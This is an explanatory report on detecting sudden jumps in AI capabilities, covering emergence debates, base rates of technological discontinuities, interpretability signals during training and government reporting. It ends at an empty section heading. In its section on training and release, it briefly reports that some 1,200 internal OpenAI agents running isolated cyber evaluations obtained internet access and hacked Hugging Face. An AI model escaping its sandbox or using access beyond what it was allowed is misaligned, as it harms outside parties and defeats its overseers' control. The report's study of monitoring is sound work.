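# Monitoring for sudden changes in AI capability, and using the results in international risk assessment

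## What a sudden change in AI capability means

An AI capability is something that an AI system can do, such as adding three-digit numbers, finding a flaw in software, or running a research experiment from start to finish. Capabilities have mostly grown along a trend, with developers spending more on each model and each model doing somewhat better than the last. A capability transition is a change in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the earlier trend and quick compared with the time needed to respond. Monitoring for capability transitions means repeating the same measurements so that somebody notices a transition in time to act.

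Whether a change counts as sudden depends on who has to respond to it. A change that takes three months is slow for a company's security team, which can tighten its access rules in a day. It is very fast for a parliament, and effectively instantaneous for a group of states negotiating a treaty. The concern is mainly about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at the time, because a dangerous new ability would probably appear in them first.

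### From training run to release

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. In a training run, computers feed the network text in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the predictions. The loss is the average error of those predictions. A run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers, some of them at leading AI companies. At intervals, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Further training then turns the raw network into a usable product, and staff run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do under stated conditions. The company uses the model internally, often for its own research,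 and later releases it to customers.

These stages overlap in practice, but their order matters a great deal for monitoring. As Chan and colleagues point out, companies first use systems that do AI research internally, and much of the data about those systems exists only inside the company. An outsider who waits for the release therefore learns of a change late. Internal systems can also affect the outside world before they are released. In 2026, roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, which were supposed to be completing cyber evaluations in isolation, obtained internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

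### Freezing water

Much of the discussion of sudden change in AI borrows from physics. Water changes very little as it cools from 20 °C to 1 °C, but at 0 °C, under ordinary air pressure, it starts turning into ice as its freely moving molecules lock into a crystal. Physicists describe this change with three terms, which *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes from Landau and Lifshitz's textbook. The control parameter is the condition that varies smoothly, in this case temperature. The order parameter is a large-scale quantity that describes the state of the whole system, in this case the degree of crystalline order. The critical threshold is the point at which the order parameter changes abruptly, in this case the freezing point.

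Freezing is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. In a second-order transition, such as iron becoming magnetic as it cools, the order parameter grows continuously from zero once the system passes the threshold. Fluctuations grow as the system approaches that threshold, so measuring them gives warning of the transition. A visible change can also come long after the system passes a threshold. Water can stay liquid for long periods a few degrees below 0°C, until a first crystal forms and the rest freezes.

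### Four kinds of change

Writers on AI use "phase transition", and looser words such as "jump" or "emergence", for four different things.

| Kind of change | What varies | What jumps | Who could see it first | Over what time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump within a training run | Amount of training so far | An ability of one model | The team that runs the training | Hours or days, perhaps less |
| Jump between models | Size or generation of the model | Score on a particular task | The developer's evaluators | Months, the gap between one model and the next |
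| Acceleration of the field | Share of AI research that AI systems do | Pace of progress | Staff of the few companies at the frontier | Months to a few years |
| Threshold crossing | Capability, rising smoothly | Consequences in the world | Evaluators, if they test for it; otherwise users, attackers or defenders | Years of approach, then possibly days |

The best-known jump within a training run involves induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. They help a model pick up patterns from the text in front of it, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads formed, in-context learning sharply improved and the loss curve briefly steepened, all in the same window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.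 For their large models, that was perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. If the window had the same width in tokens during a three-month run on ten trillion tokens, it would pass in about half an hour. Someone who tests only the finished model can't tell that the ability arrived suddenly.

Arithmetic is the standard example of a jump in capability between models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Over the same range of sizes, the loss fell smoothly. Loss averages performance over everything the model does, so it can change little while accuracy on one task changes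 a lot. However, the largest model is more than 13 times the size of the one before it, and with so few sizes tested, a steep but gradual improvement can look like a sudden jump. Researchers dispute how many such jumps are real and how many result from the choice of measure.

Long gaps between tests have the same effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that the best models of early 2023 did little better than random guessing on science questions that demand reasoning, and that by March 2025 the best models outscored PhD-level experts. A government that tested models every two years would have recorded a jump, while one that tested every release might have recorded a steep climb.

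A sudden change can be an acceleration of the whole field rather than a jump in a single model. AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to carry out parts of AI research and development. The concern is that better systems would do more of this work and produce still better systems, in a repeating cycle. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. In one of their calculations, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, provided that historical returns to research hold up and no other bottleneck appears. Each new model might still be an ordinary improvement on the one before, so a monitor that only compares successive models could miss that the improvements were coming faster.

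A threshold crossing may involve nothing unusual in the capability curve. If models get slightly better each month at finding software flaws, an ordinary month's gain could be enough for attackers to find flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. Equal progress in designing both could therefore still favour the attacker. Some developers and governments try to anticipate such points by setting capability thresholds, levels at which they have said in advance that they will act. These thresholds are guesses about where the consequences change, and if one is set too high, the consequences will change before it triggers any action.

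One kind of sudden change can also lead to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI able to stand in for human researchers would compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months, and that people would then face hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. In the terms used here, an accelerating field would bring a series of threshold crossings close together.

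### How far the physics carries over

The comparison with a phase transition is exact, or nearly so, in one narrow case. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives a phase transition for a network with a single layer of attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each token. The network's task is to copy the previous token, the first half of what an induction head does. The control parameter is the number of training examples. The two order parameters measure how far the network attends to all positions equally and how far it attends to just the preceding one.

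Writing *m* for the order parameters, the probability of finding the network in a given state has the form

p(m) ∝ exp[−Λ s(m)]

where *s* is a cost that combines misfit to the data with how unlikely the state was beforehand, and Λ is a number that grows with the size of the system. The network is most likely to sit where *s* is lowest. With softmax attention, the kind in ordinary language models, the cost has two valleys. More data deepens the copying valley relative to the other, and at about 300 examples the two are equally deep. Beyond that the lowest point lies in the copying valley, and the loss drops abruptly. That is a first-order transition. With linear attention, a simplified variant, the network goes through a second-order transition to attending everywhere equally and then drifts gradually towards copying.

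The same formula explains why physicists speak of a true phase transition only in the limit of a very large system. Suppose two states have costs that differ by 0.01. If Λ is 100, the better state is only about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and the changeover is gradual. If Λ is 10,000, it is more than 10^43 times as probable, and the changeover is abrupt. Any real network is finite, so its transitions are at least somewhat gradual.

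Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no precursor signal in the quantities an observer can measure, whereas growing fluctuations precede a second-order one. This should concern anyone designing an alarm, but the result covers only one layer and one toy task. It also describes which state the data favour at each training set size and leaves open how a particular run reaches that state, so it does not prove that successive checkpoints of a large model would show nothing in advance. It does show that the existence of a precursor has to be established case by case.

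Elsewhere the analogy is looser. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, argues that "phase transition" is more than a metaphor for language models. It relies on a 2022 definition by Jason Wei and colleagues, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This definition provides a control parameter (scale) and something like an order parameter (the score), but no theory of where the threshold lies, and a steep but smooth curve would also satisfy it. The analogy fits an acceleration of the field less well, because the quantity that jumps also affects the quantity driving it, which makes the process more like a fire spreading than water freezing. In a threshold crossing, the AI system need not change state at all. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses "phase transitions" most loosely, for "rapid but still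 governable shifts" in society, and its historical cases include the printing press, whose effects took decades to spread. "Capability transition" is the safer term because it doesn't imply a particular mechanism.

### From public statistics to company records

Three papers show how the idea of monitoring AI developed, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is an author of each. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) uses economic statistics as its model. Governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they learned about AI mostly by convening experts now and then, which was slow. The paper defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as putting measurement into practice over time. It proposes that governments build much of this capacity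 in-house and use it, among other things, to test whether products comply with regulation, compare countries and give early warning of new risks.

The paper proposed using data that were nearly all public: publication counts, benchmark scores, open-source code, and tests of products on sale. A footnote excluded access to company information beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. This made sense given the paper's premises that important technologies grow out of research anyone can already follow, and that scaling laws, the regular relation between a model's loss and the resources that go into it, give a rough picture of future systems.

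A year later Ganguli and colleagues, again including Clark, showed how rough that picture was. Scaling laws predicted a model's loss well but were poor at predicting particular abilities. They also made a point that gets less attention but is at least as much of a problem for monitoring. A language model accepts any input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone happens to try the right prompt. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players soon found that they could steer it onto any topic. An ability may therefore be discovered long after the model acquired it.

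By 2026 the premise about public research had weakened as well. Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September, and *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported on it for Axios the same day. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural-network research, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Pachocki, Horvitz and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news report *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (InfoCom, 2026). Among other proposals, the paper calls on policymakers to consider making companies, including some that employ its authors, report standard indicators to governments and independent auditors, so that they can detect the onset of an intelligence explosion. The suggested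 indicators include the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient. These figures would have to come from inside the laboratory, whereas the 2021 footnote asked only for information that a customer could see.

Researchers have not settled what the indicators should detect. In an endnote, Chan and colleagues concede that a precise working definition of an intelligence explosion is "tricky and remains an area for future work". Their definition compares the months in which a set of advances occurs with the years those advances would otherwise have taken, which nobody can observe. It also describes an explosion that is well under way, while an alarm has to go off near the beginning. Makrehchi had proposed five tests for a change of regime, including whether simple scaling models stop predicting performance and whether AI systems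 materially improve their own training without human oversight. None of the five has a measured level at which the answer changes. This matters because the 2026 paper calls for governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, and officials cannot activate them without a defined trigger.

Even with a good definition, a measurement helps only if governments receive it and act on it. Somebody has to measure what the systems can do and how fast that is changing. A government, or an auditor on its behalf, has to obtain the data from the company that holds them. Analysts have to assess whether the figures show a real change and what harm could follow. Officials have to share the assessment with other countries, some of them rivals. Those countries then have to act on it, alone or under an agreement. A one-week delay at each of these five steps would add up to five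 weeks. At the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, AI would progress about as much in that time as it does in a year at today's pace.

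## How often AI capabilities have jumped

Anyone who monitors AI test scores for sudden changes needs to know the base rate, which is how often real jumps happen in general. Suppose one new model in a hundred brings a real jump, and testing errors produce an apparent jump in another five. Then five in six alarms will be false, even if the monitor catches every real jump. If one model in five brings a real jump, most alarms will be correct. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how common jumps are, and much of the disagreement is about what to count.

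### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that only larger models have, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They plotted published scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations, and those of LaMDA, a family of Google models, made a similar jump at about 10^23.

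Their other striking case is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest versions of GPT-3 and of DeepMind's Chinchilla, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 operations, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause and suggested trying a different one. But when Google trained PaLM, which had the same basic architecture, with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, it did better than guessing, so more scale was enough to produce the ability.

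An appendix to the same paper allows a rough estimate of how often abrupt gains occur. Two of its authors sorted by hand all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of tests. By their classification, scores on 67 tasks (about a third) stayed near chance up to some point and then rose well above it, scores on 58 improved smoothly, and no model beat chance on 45. The other 40 fit none of these groups, often because the scores were noisy or unrelated to model size.

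Leaving out the 40 irregular cases, the lists include 87 tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA did no better than chance. The PaLM models, the largest of which used about eight times GPT-3's compute, beat chance on 42 of them. A mid-sized PaLM with fewer parameters and less training compute than the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA beat chance on 14 of the 42. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. A rule requiring new tests only when compute increased would have missed all 14.

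Ganguli and colleagues report that Google's program-writing models solved 6% of a set of programming problems at 68 billion parameters and 13% at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Wide gaps between model sizes can make steady growth look like a jump, but they explain this case less well because the larger model was only about twice the size of the smaller one.

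### The scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. On their account the models improve smoothly, and a harsh scoring rule makes the improvement look abrupt. Suppose the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*. The probability *p* that a given token is right is then

p = exp[−(N/c)^α]

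where *c* is a constant and α is negative, so that *p* climbs gently towards 1 as the model grows. If an answer has *L* tokens, errors are independent of each other, and only a fully correct answer scores, then the expected score is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or p^L.

The same formula works for steps instead of tokens. For an answer that takes 50 steps, it gives these figures:

| Chance that each step is right | Chance that all 50 are right | Average number of wrong steps |
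|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.5% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 60% | 0.5 |

From the top row to the bottom, the chance of getting a step right rises by a tenth, while the chance of getting the whole answer right rises more than a hundredfold. The right-hand column shows steady improvement for the same models. A small test exaggerates the effect further. A model that gets 0.5% of whole answers right will score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time, and the evaluator will then probably record that it lacks the ability.

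Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance appeared to jump with model size when only exact answers counted, but it improved smoothly when the same outputs were scored by how many tokens needed changing. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives a point only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers by the probability it had given the correct option, the jumps disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues also used harsh scoring rules to produce "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks,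 where nobody had reported any.

This was strong evidence that a scoring rule can create a jump, but weaker evidence that scoring rules account for nearly all jumps. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules, most jumps would show up under them whatever the cause. A year earlier, Wei and colleagues had found that on six emergent tasks the loss improved in small models while accuracy stayed flat, as Schaeffer's account predicts, but the loss curves did not show at what model size accuracy would start to rise sharply. On three text-generation tasks, the jump appeared under every available scoring rule, including rules that gave partial credit.

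Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the work by Schaeffer and colleagues did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) make two objections in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. First, counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade arithmetic: 2724 is only one token away from 9724, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487, but it is wrong by 7,000. Second, for part of their analysis, Schaeffer and colleagues counted an ability as emergent only if the total change in score was more than 100 times the median change between neighbouring model sizes. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% give a ratio of only 8.5, though most people would call that rise a jump.

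### When every step has to work

In some real tasks, getting most of the steps right achieves little. An intrusion into a computer network might need 50 commands in a row to work, and an attacker who gets 47 right may still be locked out. If the chance of success per command rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the attacker's overall success rate rises from 8% to 60%. The jump in danger is real even though the model improved smoothly, and a score that gave partial credit would hide it.

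In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) concede much of this. They write that people often care about the all-or-nothing score, and that it is unclear whether anyone can predict it from the smooth one. They also suspect that researchers tend to look for a smooth measure only after seeing the jump.

How sudden the consequences are also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If an attacker can retry freely, with independent attempts and no risk of detection, a 0.5% success rate per attempt gives about a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The system therefore becomes dangerous at a much lower level of skill than its score for a single attempt suggests. A system that corrects its own mistakes also does better than the formula predicts, because an early error no longer ruins the answer. A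 monitor therefore needs the success rate per step, the success rate for the whole task, and an estimate of how many attempts an attacker could make.

### Predicting abilities

A steep jump is much less of a problem for a monitor if it is predictable. One approach to predicting jumps uses training loss in place of model size. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and others, who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints on twelve tasks. On several tasks, including school mathematics and a broad knowledge exam, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a particular value, then rose abruptly. That value was much the same for all three sizes. On two broad exams, the jump remained when the researchers used smoother scores. Loss is therefore a useful warning sign, but the models covered only two orders of magnitude, and a later study by Elhady and others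 found two models that predicted text equally well but differed greatly in what they could do.

Another approach predicts a model's scores from those of other models. Shah and colleagues report that Ruan and others found three underlying factors that explained most of the variation in eight standard benchmarks across many model families. The main factor rose smoothly over five orders of magnitude of compute, and the method accurately predicted abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Predictions work best for averages. Gadre and others predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of its training compute. Owen extrapolated scores on broad benchmarks over a tenfold increase in compute and found errors of up to 20 points. Individual tasks were often harder to predict.

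Research from 2025 and 2026 has made the dispute more precise but has not settled it. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of publicly ranked models, 1,186 in one and 4,569 in the other, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But if each family of models jumps at a different size, the average over all families will look gradual. Gu and others (2025) found sharp transitions when they mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. Below a certain share of the mixture, a model memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. The transition also appeared in the loss, so the scoring rule can't explain it.

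Zhao and others (2026) showed how both sides could be partly right. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, varying only the random starting point. Near the size at which the ability appears, each network either had the ability or largely lacked it, but the proportion that had it rose smoothly with size. A similar split appeared when they partly reset two small language models and retrained them 80 times. A developer normally trains a frontier model once, so it sees only one of the possible outcomes. Nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to check whether the result carries over. If it does, failing to find an ability in one model is weaker evidence than it seems that a second model trained in the same way will lack it.

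Berti and colleagues conclude that an abrupt score curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and that better evidence would be a mechanism inside the network that explains the new ability. Researchers have looked for such a mechanism for only a handful of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue. Some jumps in narrow abilities are real and others come from the scoring, and a monitor often can't tell which from the curve alone.

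### The case for continuity

A jump on one task is less alarming than a jump on all tasks at once. Shah and colleagues give the fullest argument that general jumps are unlikely. They assume "approximate continuity", that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as compute, data and research effort increase. DeepMind's plan depends on this assumption, which allows the company to test safeguards on today's models and extend them to slightly better ones. The plan can tolerate sudden improvements as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model that suddenly excels at one step of an attack may still fail at the others.

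They support the assumption by arguing that broad measures have so far moved smoothly, citing the prediction studies by Owen, Gadre and Ruan. They add that large jumps are rare even on single tasks. Most reported jumps are 50 percentage points or less, and a search of the literature found only a few from chance to above 90%. Their examples are GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task that a contest had selected to trip up language models. Both jumps involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in compute, so tests at intermediate sizes might have shown gradual improvement. They also find the proposed mechanisms for a future jump unconvincing. The mechanism they take most seriously is a threshold effect, in which reasoning becomes coherent enough to unlock many abilities at once. They reply that thresholds are common in other fields, yet large jumps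 are still rare.

The remaining claim is that large jumps have historically been rare in any technology that many people are working hard to improve. Those people work on many separate problems. If all the problems need solving, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, overall progress is the sum of many small gains, so it varies proportionally less than any one of them.

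AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in areas from ship size to superconductors. It measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. If a record stood at 600 units, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had one of more than a hundred. In 12 trends, or 32%, a jump of more than a hundred years was also a clear break from a well-established trend. Ten events caused all of these large, clear jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, which delivered about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. On average, 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps.

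The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong forum post, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guesses that four of the 50, or 8%, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and thinks even this may be too high. AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no jump of more than ten years in either. One was the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest when AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, won it in 2012, though there were only two earlier years to compare it with.

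These numbers have two weaknesses for monitoring AI. First, the size of a jump depends on the trend the analyst expected. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier data. Second, and more seriously, AI Impacts did not count jumps of less than ten years. That threshold would exclude two years of AI progress arriving overnight, which would be an emergency for most governments.

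*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) shows that some of the largest jumps in technology came from smooth trends that crossed a threshold. Aircraft speeds had been rising for years, but aircraft could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when their range reached about 1,600 miles. The record speed then quadrupled. Long-range missiles followed the same pattern in 1957, and Grace argues that someone tracking the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the jump. For AI, this suggests tracking the component skills of a dangerous task long before any model can do all of it.

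### Whether a feedback loop breaks the pattern

In all of these historical cases, people improved the technology. Makrehchi sets out the opposing view that AI systems improve themselves in a feedback loop and their capabilities spread too fast for standards, regulation or treaties to constrain them. Makrehchi finds evidence on both sides and notes that societies have absorbed past ruptures by building new institutions. This precedent offers little reassurance if AI systems improve themselves faster than people can build those institutions.

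Shah and colleagues accept that such a loop is plausible. They expect capabilities to rise continuously relative to inputs such as research effort, which does not limit how fast capabilities rise per month. If AI systems do the research, research effort itself rises steeply, and capabilities can leap in a short time while staying on trend relative to effort. They propose that AI also do much of the safety work, so that preparation speeds up along with the danger. This might work inside a company that has the systems and chooses to use them that way, but a ministry with twelve analysts and a quarterly reporting cycle would still experience a jump.

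*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models whether the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research can sustain itself. The answer depends on the product of three numbers: the return to research effort, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms. If the product is above 1, each round of improvement produces a larger one. The paper measures capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. It estimates that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on the index were worth about 15% more research effort. A rough calculation from the last two years puts the true figure below that, although the paper stresses that the response of research to AI capability is largely unknown. The historical record therefore still seems usable, but the loop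 is a reason to check regularly whether the record still applies.

### What a monitor can assume

Monitors should treat jumps in narrow abilities as routine. If a monitor lists abilities that current models lack, PaLM's results on BIG-Bench suggest that a generation with about ten times the compute could perform clearly above chance on a third to a half of them. This range is useful for planning but is not a forecast, because BIG-Bench is not a sample of dangerous abilities. Jumps from chance to reliable performance are much rarer. A few known cases, compared with a catalogue of 137 emergent abilities, suggest a rate of perhaps 2% per ability per generation. Even at that rate, a monitor that tracks 20 independent dangerous abilities has about a one-in-three chance of seeing such a jump in any one generation.

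The direct evidence on general capability is reassuring but limited. Even ten generations without a general jump would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as 26% per generation. The case for a lower figure therefore rests mainly on the history of other technologies. The rate from that history, 1.4% per data point, is biased upward because the trends were chosen for their jumps, and downward because it excludes jumps equal to less than a century of progress at the earlier rate. A few per cent per generation is a defensible assumption, but anyone who uses it should say that it is a judgement.

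Both rates are per generation, on the assumption that each generation uses roughly ten times as much compute as the last. If AI systems start to shorten the time between generations, the same rates will mean more jumps per year.

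## Signs inside a training run

Training a new model takes weeks or months, and during that time its developer can look for signs that an ability is forming. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on these signs. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. Much of it goes back to two early cases in mostly small networks, one involving arithmetic and the other the copying of patterns.

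### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer network to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30%) for 40,000 passes, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but failed on the others, which means it had memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and Power and others first reported it in 2022.

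Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, represents the angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two angles with a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here the frequency *w* sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap round the circle. For every possible answer *c*, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when *c* is correct. At any one frequency some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores high on all of them. Removing those five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the others slightly improved it.

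Knowing the mechanism let the researchers define two progress measures, quantities computed from a model's internals that change before its visible ability does. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the output, so it falls as the new mechanism improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on them.

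| Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | What the network is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls | Memorising the training pairs |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises | Building the new mechanism |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Discarding the memorised answers |

For 8,000 passes, the ordinary training and test scores gave almost no sign that the mechanism was forming. The test score jumped in the last phase, when weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller parameters, removed the memorised answers.

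Restricted loss is hard to use as an alarm because the researchers could compute it only after finding the five frequencies by analyzing the finished network. They write that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come, and that the analysis took a lot of manual work and applies to small networks on one task.

Later research has tried to remove the need for hindsight. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) measures synergy, the information that neurons carry jointly but not individually. Measuring synergy doesn't require knowing the mechanism the network eventually learns. The paper reports that early peaks in synergy can predict whether a network will grok, though again in small networks doing modular arithmetic. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) examined a measure based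 on the curvature of the loss, but found that it could distinguish runs that grokked from the others only in retrospect.

Grokking also occurs under unusual conditions. The network sees a small data set thousands of times under strong weight decay, whereas a language model trains on an enormous data set. Barez and colleagues report that no study has shown that the numerical findings hold in large-scale training.

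### The copying circuit

Induction heads, the pattern-copying circuits described earlier, are closer to practice because they form in real language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured how much a model gains from context by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. Loss is measured in nats, and a loss one nat lower means the model gives the right token about 2.7 times the probability. In models of many sizes, the gain was less than 0.15 nats before 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, or roughly 1.5 times the probability, and it stayed there for the rest of training.

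The models' outputs changed in the way expected from the circuit. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing the name "Dursley" once it had appeared in the text. They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" the first time it appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

An induction head normally needs two layers, one to note which token came before and another to use that information. To test whether this circuit caused the improvement, the researchers altered the attention mechanism so that a single layer could do both. One-layer models, which had never learned much from context, then did, and deeper models did so earlier in training than before. In small models, the researchers also switched off individual heads, and much of the gain from context disappeared when they switched off the induction heads. They had no such test for their largest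 models and could compare the curves at only 15 points in training, so the evidence for those models is a coarse correlation.

Several later studies found that internal changes preceded visible ones in other language models. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chen and others in which attention heads that track grammatical structure formed before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing this tracking delayed the improvement, which suggests that it helped cause it. In work by Zucchet and others, circuits for recalling facts formed while factual knowledge had plateaued, and performance then rose quickly.

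Other studies record an internal change without establishing whether it came before a visible one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that the score of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, rose from about 50% to above 90% on a grammar test between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, and that the model's internal activity changed markedly over the same period. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce the internal state to two numbers per layer. One measures how easily the model's representations distinguish one document from another, and the other measures how many independent directions the representations vary in. As text passed through the layers of Pythia-1.4B, these numbers moved towards the values typical of trained models in later versions of the model but not in early ones. The researchers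 interpret this change as a phase transition.

These results are encouraging for the use of a model's internals as a source of warnings, but in every case the researchers knew which ability they were looking for, and the models had already learned it.

### Watching the loss and the outputs

A developer who doesn't know what to look for can start with the training loss, which the training software records anyway. A transition that affects enough of the text makes the loss fall faster for a while, as happened when induction heads formed. Most transitions are too small to have a visible effect. Suppose a new skill matters for one token in 10,000 and lowers the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, a large improvement. The average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats, too little to notice. Barez and colleagues warn that a smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that nothing has changed.

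Testing every checkpoint for one particular ability is far more sensitive. The comparison of the 500th and 50th tokens is a good template for such tests because it subtracts most of the model's general competence and leaves the ability of interest. However, somebody has to think of the ability in advance.

Tracking the loss on individual tokens avoids that drawback. The developer sets aside a fixed sample of text and records, at every checkpoint, how well the model predicts each token in it. Barez and colleagues report that Chang and others did this for a million tokens across five training runs and found sudden rises and falls in the loss on particular tokens, which recurred at consistent points in different runs. A method named POLCA also groups examples whose losses change together. It has found concepts that models learned abruptly but that did not show up in the overall loss curve. Another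 approach uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that assumes the run passes through a few distinct phases, to infer from many training metrics when the run moved from one phase to the next.

Grouping tokens this way can show that something changed without showing what. If the loss suddenly falls on 300 tokens, most of them in computer code, an analyst still has to work out whether the model has learned to close brackets or to exploit a memory error. The sample also has to contain text that would reveal a dangerous ability.

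### The local learning coefficient

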